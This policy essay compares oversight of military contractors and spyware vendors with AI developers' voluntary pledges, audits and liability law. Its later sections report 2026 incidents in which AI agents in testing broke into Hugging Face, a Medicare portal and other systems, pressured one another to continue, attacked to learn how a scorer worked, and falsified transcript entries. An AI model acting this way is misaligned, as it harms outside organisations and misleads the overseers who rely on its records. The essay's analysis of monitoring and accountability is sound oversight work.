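The code's limits are clearer. Wagner never joined, and its main customer, the Russian state, did not want it to. The State Department wanted restraint because Nisour Square had damaged its relations with the Iraqi government, which later refused Blackwater a licence to operate. The department also bought enough security work for companies to care what it wanted. Without such a customer, the code would probably never have progressed beyond its 700 signatures.

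### The Pall Mall code for hacking tools

Britain and France launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to do something similar for commercial hacking tools, including spyware. *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is its nearest equivalent to the Montreux Document. Governments that support the code say they will consider the risk of repression when they license exports and will limit each licence to a specific user and a lawful purpose. They also agree to put their own use of hacking tools under independent oversight and to assess vendors' respect for human rights before buying.

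The code is weak on the measure that worked for security contractors. Its supporters promise only to be "exploring opportunities" for formal processes to exclude irresponsible vendors, not to stop buying from them. Seventeen of the code's 47 practices begin with some version of that phrase.

*Can the Pall Mall Process Curb Spyware Abuse?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that 27 countries had signed *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* by July 2026. The British government's log of changes to the code shows that the United States joined after the launch. Israel and India, where important vendors are based, were not taking part, and neither was Spain, which has bought Pegasus. The code has no procedure for dealing with a signatory that breaks its commitments.

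The vendors that caused the most concern have mostly been absent too. Martin (2026) reports in *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms* that the 2024 launch attracted large technology and cybersecurity firms, but none of the controversial businesses whose products had been linked to abuses. NSO later made an unsolicited submission. TechNadu's *Spyware Vendor’s Pall Mall Claims Trigger Civil Society Backlash* reports the organisers' reply that this did not count as participation or as approval of NSO's practices. The submission emphasised strict export licensing, but NSO had not said which clients it had dropped for misuse.

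People involved in the Pall Mall Process disagree about whether to admit companies like NSO. An adviser at Amnesty International told The Record that governments should exclude companies with NSO's history until they show a commitment to reform. Many participants wanted them involved, hoping they would change. Excluding NSO could drive it towards less scrupulous customers, but including it could help it look respectable without changing anything. Membership with certification and a complaints procedure would reduce the second risk, because NSO would have to accept scrutiny in return for looking respectable. The process does not yet have a membership scheme of this kind.

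On 11 November 2026 the process produced guidelines for companies. Governments, not companies, endorsed them, and only 14 of the 43 governments at the conference did so. Under the guidelines, businesses that develop, sell or finance hacking tools should vet their customers, build in technical safeguards, and stop sales and support when serious misuse is a credible risk. There are no penalties, and Martin writes that pressure is expected to come from the governments that buy the tools and license their export.

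In *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*, Starks (2026) quotes several advocates who wanted more. Access Now had asked for mandatory kill switches, which would let someone disable a tool after sale. Gayatri Khandhadai of the Business and Human Rights Centre wanted binding conditions in government contracts, the step that gave the security contractors' code its force. Allison Pytlak of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, said countries were taking measures at home but nobody had a coherent way to track them.

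Contract conditions might still work less well for spyware than they did for guards. Blackwater's guards harmed the State Department's interests when they killed civilians, whereas a vendor whose spyware an agency uses against a journalist has usually given its customer what it wanted. Alexandra Paulus of the German Institute for International and Security Affairs doubts that governments which consider these tools important to national security will voluntarily accept any means of being held to account.

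Governments that want restraint can refuse to buy from vendors that supply abusive states, but those vendors have other customers. Recorded Future's *From Pegasus to Pall Mall* predicts that the industry will split, with some vendors serving the code's signatories and others serving markets where abuse is likely.

### What AI developers have promised

AI developers have mostly written their own rules. Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, setting out which safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. The company pledged to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and under it Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

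A reasonable argument for the change is that if one careful developer stops and the others carry on, dangerous models may arrive almost as soon, from companies that take fewer precautions. But people valued the pledge because it was supposed to hold when it was hard to keep, and competition is the main thing that makes pausing hard. Anthropic could also withdraw the pledge much more easily than a security contractor could leave its association, since no major customer is known to have required the pledge when buying Claude.

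Developers' rules on military use are unstable too. Sarah Shoker led OpenAI's geopolitics team for about three years and often gave feedback on these rules before she left in 2025. In *A Few Observations on AI Companies and Their Military Usage Policies*, she argues that the rules are vague and change often because this preserves "optionality" for company leaders. OpenAI had a ban on all military use when she joined in 2021, but in 2024 it replaced the ban with language she considers vague.

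Shoker's best example is an American military trial of drone swarms that used OpenAI's open models. In February 2026 a spokesperson said the work would have to comply with OpenAI's usage policy. As Shoker describes it, the disputed part was a tool that turned spoken orders into digital instructions. Whether that breaks a rule against building weapons depends on whether the tool counts as part of the weapon. OpenAI's later agreement with the Pentagon excluded using its technology to "direct" autonomous weapons, and she suspects this still allows a model to be used for other functions inside such a weapon.

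Shoker relied on public reporting and inferred the leaders' motives, though her inference is well informed. Some vagueness is also hard to avoid with a general-purpose product. Blackwater could tell a guard when to open fire, but OpenAI can't list every task that might contribute to an attack, from translating a message to scheduling fuel deliveries. Whatever its cause, vagueness makes a rule almost impossible to audit, because an auditor who finds a model in a drone swarm can't tell whether the company has broken its promise.

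### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns the developer xAI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that the accord is one page long and that Trump called the approach "self-policing". The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

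1. Internal controls to monitor models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and to stop models from getting into computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work and fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator to check the same things.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive both sets of reports and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

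The accord names no common auditor or testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, although the companies will meet regularly to develop standards. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and presumably negotiate what the auditor examines. An auditor that is too strict may not be rehired the next year. Financial auditors have the same reason to be lenient, but they check a company's accounts against rules that the company didn't write.

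Officials and the companies set deadlines at a meeting on 3 December. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, each company should form its internal team and hire an auditor by the end of 2026. By 31 January 2027, the companies should have minimum standards for their internal controls, and they will "aim" to have held a first meeting of the board committee. The deadline for hiring auditors is therefore a month before the deadline for the minimum standards that the auditors would presumably use.

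The accord goes further than the Pall Mall guidelines in one respect, since the companies themselves signed it. But its four layers lack two things that the security contractors eventually got: a way for people who are harmed to complain, and customers who must stop buying from a company that fails its audit.

### Who could play the State Department's part?

The US government enforced the security contractors' code and could enforce one for AI developers too. But in its dispute with Anthropic, it used its buying power to demand "any lawful use" of Claude, which meant fewer restrictions. Its interests are closer to the public's on other questions. A department that runs a model on its own networks doesn't want the model to leak secrets or break into systems by itself, so it has good reason to demand an audit of those risks, but much less reason to demand an audit of how it uses the model on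 other people.

Allied governments might be better enforcers when they buy models for civilian work, because a health ministry or tax office gains nothing from weak safeguards. If several governments required a satisfactory audit before buying, a developer that passed would also have a certificate to show other customers. But none of these governments is as important to OpenAI as the State Department was to a bodyguard company.

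Large businesses provide much more of the developers' income, and they already ask their software suppliers for outside security reports. A bank will insist that a developer protect the bank's data and give warning before changing a model. But the bank loses nothing if another customer uses the same model to attack a hospital. Business customers can therefore demand protection for themselves while ignoring harm to strangers, whom the security contractors' code was meant to protect.

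Insurers care about harm to strangers when they have to pay for it. Many businesses have had to adopt stronger login checks to get cyber insurance, and an insurer could similarly require an AI developer to pass an audit. This depends on developers fearing large claims, and courts have so far given them little reason to fear claims over what customers do. An insurer can also protect itself by excluding AI from the policy, which does not help the hospital. A very rich developer can also do without insurance.

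Investors gained some power over Anthropic when it listed its shares in November. A listed company that misleads shareholders about a serious risk can face lawsuits and fines, so its statements about safety now have legal consequences they lacked when it was private. Shareholders would welcome an audit that prevented another shutdown like the one in June, but they would be less pleased with an auditor who recommended delaying a profitable model for a year.

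None of these groups has both the State Department's wish for restraint and its power to enforce it. Together they might get developers to accept regular audits of security and reliability, which would be useful, but they probably would not have made Anthropic keep its pledge to pause.

### When the law enforces the promise

A developer with millions of customers makes its promises in public, and in the United States even voluntary promises can create legal risk, because state consumer protection laws forbid companies to deceive their customers. *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI separately on 14 October 2026, alleging that it had misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, and that Texas sued nine days later. No court has decided these claims.

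On 21 October a New Mexico court ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in civil penalties after a jury found that Facebook had made deceptive statements about privacy and other matters. Meta says it will appeal. Consumer deception laws constrain a vendor like NSO much less, because it sells to governments rather than ordinary consumers. A company is also easier to sue over a precise promise than a vague one, so lawyers may advise developers to write safety policies even looser than the military rules that Shoker describes.

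California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can still revise its framework if it publishes the new version and the reasons for the change, so the law wouldn't have prevented Anthropic from dropping its pledge. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 40 minutes of revenue at the rate Anthropic reported in February.

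Laws on auditing, such as Illinois's audit law and California's registry of AI auditors, address other weaknesses of the White House accord. A company can't drop a legally required audit when it finds the results inconvenient. A registry lets the public see who offers audits, but it doesn't make those auditors independent as long as the developer chooses and pays them.

The European Union has the strongest powers. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test the models, protect them against theft, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask for access to the source code. It can require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or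 €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with turnover of $14 billion could be fined up to $420 million, more than twice the full value of Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon.

European law can also make a voluntary standard worth following. In October the EU published the reference of its first harmonised standard under the AI Act, which covers quality management for high-risk systems. These systems fall under separate rules from general-purpose models. Companies don't have to use the standard, but those that do are presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. Like the security contractors that accept a code, they get something they want in return, but from a regulator rather than a customer.

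Like the State Department, the Commission also has the advantage of controlling access to a market that a large developer doesn't want to lose. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which are the uses that prompt comparisons between AI developers and spyware vendors.

### What an auditor can find

An auditor of a spyware vendor first has to work out which company to audit. Ten resellers have helped NSO sell Pegasus, according to an Atlantic Council report described in *Policymakers Ignore Spyware Middlemen Driving Global Proliferation* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026). A 2021 sale to Bangladesh involved an Intellexa reseller and a broker, a Swiss company operating from the British Virgin Islands. An audit of any one of these companies could find nothing wrong because the relevant contract was in another company's files. If the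 auditor did find something, the owners could close the business and start again under a new name.

OpenAI and Anthropic can't easily close down to avoid a bad audit, because they are tied to their data centres and closing would destroy a business worth hundreds of billions of dollars. An auditor can also use their logs, and outsiders can repeat its tests on the public versions of the models. For example, if an auditor claimed that a model refused to write ransomware, a university researcher could test the claim the same afternoon.

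Testing still has limits. Suppose an auditor sends a model 3,000 randomly chosen harmful requests and it refuses them all. The auditor can then be 95% confident that the model complies with fewer than about one such request in 1,000. If users send a million requests of that kind each month, up to a thousand could still succeed. Real attackers also try different wordings until one works and then tell other people about it, whereas the auditor's requests were chosen at random.

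A developer may release a new version of a model before an auditor finishes examining the old one. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.2 in November, so a six-month audit of Fable 5 would have ended after Fable 5.2 was on sale. An auditor can instead examine how the company tests each new version, which is closer to what certifiers do with security contractors. But a company can follow all its procedures and still release a dangerous model.

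Auditors, like developers, can't see what customers do with a model's answers or what people do with copies of an open-weight model they have downloaded and modified.

Military use is the largest gap. Anthropic can't read what the Department of War asks Claude Gov, so neither can an auditor it hires. The auditor could confirm that the contract forbids mass surveillance of Americans and that the model performed well in tests before delivery. But to find out whether the department kept to the contract, the auditor would need the department's records, which the White House accord doesn't oblige the department to share.

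## What if the AI system itself does what no customer asked for?

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had broken into other organisations' systems during testing or training. Neither the companies nor any customer had asked for the intrusions. Comparisons with spyware vendors and military contractors usually treat the customer as the source of danger, so they don't account for such cases.

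### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had switched off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities, and it meant to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. The agents got onto the internet anyway and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and data. According to OpenAI's technical report, they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private code repositories and gained administrator-level control of a group of machines. An internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of this, and GPT-5.6 Sol did the rest.

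OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, another group that studies AI risks, to examine the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 agents had used an unsanctioned message board to send one another more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in the attack.

Many of these agents had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test. METR concluded that they were looking for a way to make the automatic scorer pass them anyway, and that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) puts more weight on a search for ready-made solutions. It adds that OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that those 198 included 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board.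 Many agents already had an answer that would have passed, but they wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had got it, so the attack couldn't have improved their scores.

The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task and unethical. METR says the agents joined in because they expected the group's research to be useful and tended to help other agents. In one case OpenAI describes, an agent stopped because it might do "unauthorized real infrastructure harm", until another agent gave it a six-minute deadline and told it to go ahead. If security guards had written such messages, prosecutors would use them as evidence of intent. Nobody knows whether an agent's written reasoning reflects anything like a person's intent, and criminal law doesn't treat it as showing intent.

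METR's investigation had limits. Its team spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the period under review and could remove non-public information from the report. The team relied on AI agents, which it called "often-unreliable", to read more than a thousand long transcripts. METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. It acknowledged that it had considered the risk of discouraging other developers from inviting outsiders in when it edited the report, though it stood by its conclusions. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so the evidence about what OpenAI's staff knew comes mainly from OpenAI.

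### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI's account of its own conduct is fairly unflattering, which makes it easier to believe. An internal team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, but on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after the agents had knocked out an internal service, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They took the service offline and made repairs, and the tests resumed on 7 July. The leaders handling that incident did not understand the significance of the message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

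Hugging Face caught the intrusion itself. It announced the attack on 16 July and reported it to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. OpenAI investigated and found the connection only after a further alarm on 19 July, about its own network. It told Hugging Face on 20 July and the public on 21 July. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he believed OpenAI had "no malicious intent".

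### Anthropic's search of its own tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems, with the first incident in April. Because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, the outside firm running the tests, Anthropic had wrongly told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access.

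The three models behaved differently when they found signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it had reached a real company but continued the attack. It got into a database containing several hundred rows of the company's data.
- Claude Mythos 5 considered whether it was on the real internet and wrongly decided that it wasn't. It published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems, and used passwords and keys from one of them to get further into a security company's network.
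- An internal research model broke into one company's application but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

Anthropic thinks these incidents were closer to an operational failure than a training failure. That reasonably describes the third incident, but it doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued after it worked out that the company was real. Anthropic hopes that newer models behave better, although it accepts that three uncontrolled cases can't prove this.

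### Eighty-three days to tell Australia

On 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one government health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of emails and texts tabled in parliament to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, after searching its past records. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, at an address meant for security tips from the public.

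Staff first saw the email the following afternoon. The news reached the Prime Minister's office nine days after the email was sent. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records or personal information.

| | Hugging Face | Organisations in Anthropic's tests | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | 11–13 July | April onwards | 19 June |
| Developer identified it | 20 July | 23–24 July | By 12 August |
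| Developer told the victim | 20 July | 27 July | 10 September |
| Had the victim noticed? | Yes | No, in the two cases where Anthropic had reached the organisation | No |

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry on 6 October and said the company had waited because it wanted to understand more of the facts. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the Medicare breach "might not have been discovered" without OpenAI's email. By then OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents in which its agents had done things nobody intended. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026), the company was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025.

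### What spyware can teach here

Spyware offers little guidance because it doesn't choose its own targets. Computer worms are a better comparison because they spread by themselves. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm that disabled thousands of computers. He said he had not meant to do damage, but an appeals court upheld his conviction because he had intended the unauthorised access. Nobody at OpenAI is known to have intended the agents to enter Hugging Face or Medicare, so that reasoning would be hard to apply to OpenAI's staff.

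### Supervising staff who exceed their orders

Military contractors are a more useful comparison here because guards can exceed their orders. After the Nisour Square shootings, the US State Department sent its own agents out with Blackwater convoys, put cameras in the vehicles and recorded radio traffic. A developer can supervise AI agents much more thoroughly, because it can record every command an agent gives and use other software to check the records as they arrive. OpenAI says the monitoring it uses for public products would have flagged the Hugging Face activity as unsafe, but it wasn't using that monitoring in the test.

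An employer can't watch its guards all the time, so it relies on their fear of dismissal or prison, but an agent has no job or freedom to lose. OpenAI's agents did respond, in a sense, to what the scorer might see, but some responded by tampering with the evidence. METR found small falsified entries in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. It concluded that the entries were aimed at the scorer rather than at people, but they could also mislead a human supervisor reading the same transcript. A developer therefore needs records that its agents can't alter.

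Someone also has to act on what the monitoring finds. OpenAI received an alarm two weeks before the attack and let the test continue. People made that decision, so the agents' autonomy is not to blame for everything that happened.

### When the developer is the only witness

The security contractors' code of conduct requires companies to write a report when their staff fire a weapon, injure someone or damage property. Such rules partly depend on guards telling the truth, but a shooting usually leaves witnesses, and the Iraqi government knew about Nisour Square the same day. Most victims of the AI agents seem not to have noticed anything. A duty to report is more important for AI developers than for contractors because the developer may be the only one who knows what happened.

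The rule would have to specify when the reporting period begins. European data protection law gives companies 72 hours after they become aware of a personal data breach. If a similar rule had covered the Medicare intrusion, OpenAI would have had to report it by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But the rule would not have shortened the 54 days between the intrusion and when OpenAI recorded it. It could even encourage developers not to look for intrusions, because the period would begin only once they knew of one. Anthropic told its victims within four days of starting its review, but it started the review three months after the first intrusion. Developers should therefore also have a duty to search their agents' records promptly.

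### Can a manager be responsible for an AI agent?

Command responsibility is the rule that a superior can be guilty because of subordinates' crimes. Broadly, prosecutors must prove that the superior effectively controlled the subordinates, knew or should have known about the crimes, and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The International Criminal Court sets a stricter test for civilian superiors, who must have known about the crimes or consciously disregarded clear information about them. The Montreux Document applies the rule to managers of military contractors, but notes that a contract alone doesn't create this responsibility.

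The doctrine concerns war crimes and similar offences, so it doesn't cover a break-in at Hugging Face. But much of it can still be applied to judging managers. OpenAI had more power over its agents than any officer has over soldiers, because it could stop them all at once. Given the warnings from May to July, it arguably should have known that its agents were exceeding their limits. It's less clear that staff should have foreseen an attack on another company.

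The doctrine fails first because it requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and an AI agent can't legally commit one. It also fails because the duty to punish has little meaning when a superior can't dismiss an agent in the ordinary sense or hand it to a prosecutor. The closest equivalent is shutting down the model. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on this family of models by 23 July, then found another version and shut that down on the 29th. Prosecuting a guard may deter his colleagues, but there is no reason to think that retiring a model deters other models.

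Retraining could do more than punishment, because it can change how every copy of a model behaves. But training can also reinforce unwanted behaviour. OpenAI found that attempts to probe its systems had become more common during a training run that contributed to the research model, and that the training had then reinforced them. A developer in that position shares the blame, as a contractor would if it paid bonuses to guards who broke the rules.

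### Workplace safety and escaped reservoirs

Workplace safety law doesn't need a guilty subordinate, because liability depends on whether the business controlled a risk. In Britain and Australia, the business's duty also covers people who don't work for it. In 1993 an English court upheld the conviction of the trustees of London's Science Museum because bacteria in its cooling system had put passers-by at risk, although prosecutors hadn't proved that anyone had breathed them in. A similar rule for AI could penalise a developer for a badly contained test before the agents did serious damage.

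Australian safety law also requires businesses to report some dangerous incidents immediately, even if nobody was hurt, and to preserve the site. OpenAI's discovery on 5 July was that kind of near miss. If OpenAI had been required to tell a regulator then, someone outside the company could have asked whether it was safe to resume testing two days later. The comparison is weak because factory inspectors have decades of accidents to learn from, while nobody yet knows which precautions are enough for agents that can find unknown flaws in the software meant to contain them.

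Liability for dangerous activities is stricter. In *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The owner had used competent engineers and hadn't been careless himself, but England's highest court made him pay because he had brought something dangerous onto his land and it had escaped. American law treats blasting similarly. Under such a rule, Hugging Face could recover its losses without proving which alarm OpenAI should have acted on. This would help because OpenAI holds most of the evidence. The case for strict liability is stronger here than for a customer's crime, since no outsider's decision comes between the developer and the harm.

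Courts probably won't apply the rule to AI agents without legislation, because it mostly covers physical harm and Australia's High Court absorbed *Rylands* into ordinary negligence in 1994. If the rule applied only to tests, developers might test less and release models whose dangers they hadn't measured, so it would also have to cover harm by agents after release. Compensation would have been small in the known cases, since it depends on what the victim lost. Safety law is better suited to near misses, and strict liability can compensate victims when prevention fails.

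### Australia's plan

The Australian government has moved towards the safety model. On 10 November Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 recommendations from a review of the Medicare incident and announced a new AI safety regulator. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the regulator could penalise companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents "rapidly". UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents* lists other duties under consideration, including a duty to maintain safety controls throughout a model's development, which would cover tests and training as well as products on sale.

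The review also suggested making it a crime for a company to fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm when a model it developed "engages in harmful conduct". Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said companies should never be able to argue that "someone didn't know the computer was loaded". The proposed offence solves the main problem with command responsibility, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that the AI system itself had committed a crime. They would still have to persuade a court that the company's precautions were unreasonable.

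Much of this has only been promised. The review's third recommendation is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting, as Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) notes. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published recommendations create no new duty and set no start date. The government hopes to introduce legislation in 2027. It has not published the review's findings, and Services Australia, which took more than a day to notice OpenAI's email, helped conduct the review.

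OpenAI may face no penalty in Australia. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police told the parliamentary inquiry they had not opened an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime. It also says that companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from future penalties. That seems sensible when victims often can't detect the intrusion, provided the protection covers the reporting and not any earlier carelessness.

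### The American response

US Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion in September. On 30 September, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection and competition agency, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. Axios reported that the FTC's inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, so the intrusion can't have been what originally prompted it.

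The FTC can act against deceptive business practices and against unfair ones that cause consumers substantial harm. It has used these powers against companies that failed to protect their own customers' data. The intrusions didn't harm Hugging Face and Services Australia as customers of OpenAI, so these powers are harder to apply to them. The FTC would have an easier case if a developer had misled the public about how safely it tested its agents.

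Neither country yet has an investigator for these incidents comparable to plane crash investigators, who don't need the airline's permission and don't let it edit their findings. METR has called for independent investigations into why agents misbehave. The Decoder reports that these could take weeks or months and would examine whether particular training runs had encouraged the misbehaviour. METR could enter OpenAI only because the company invited it. Australia's planned checks of models might not fill this gap, because testing how a model behaves now is different from finding out why it broke into a government website six months ago.
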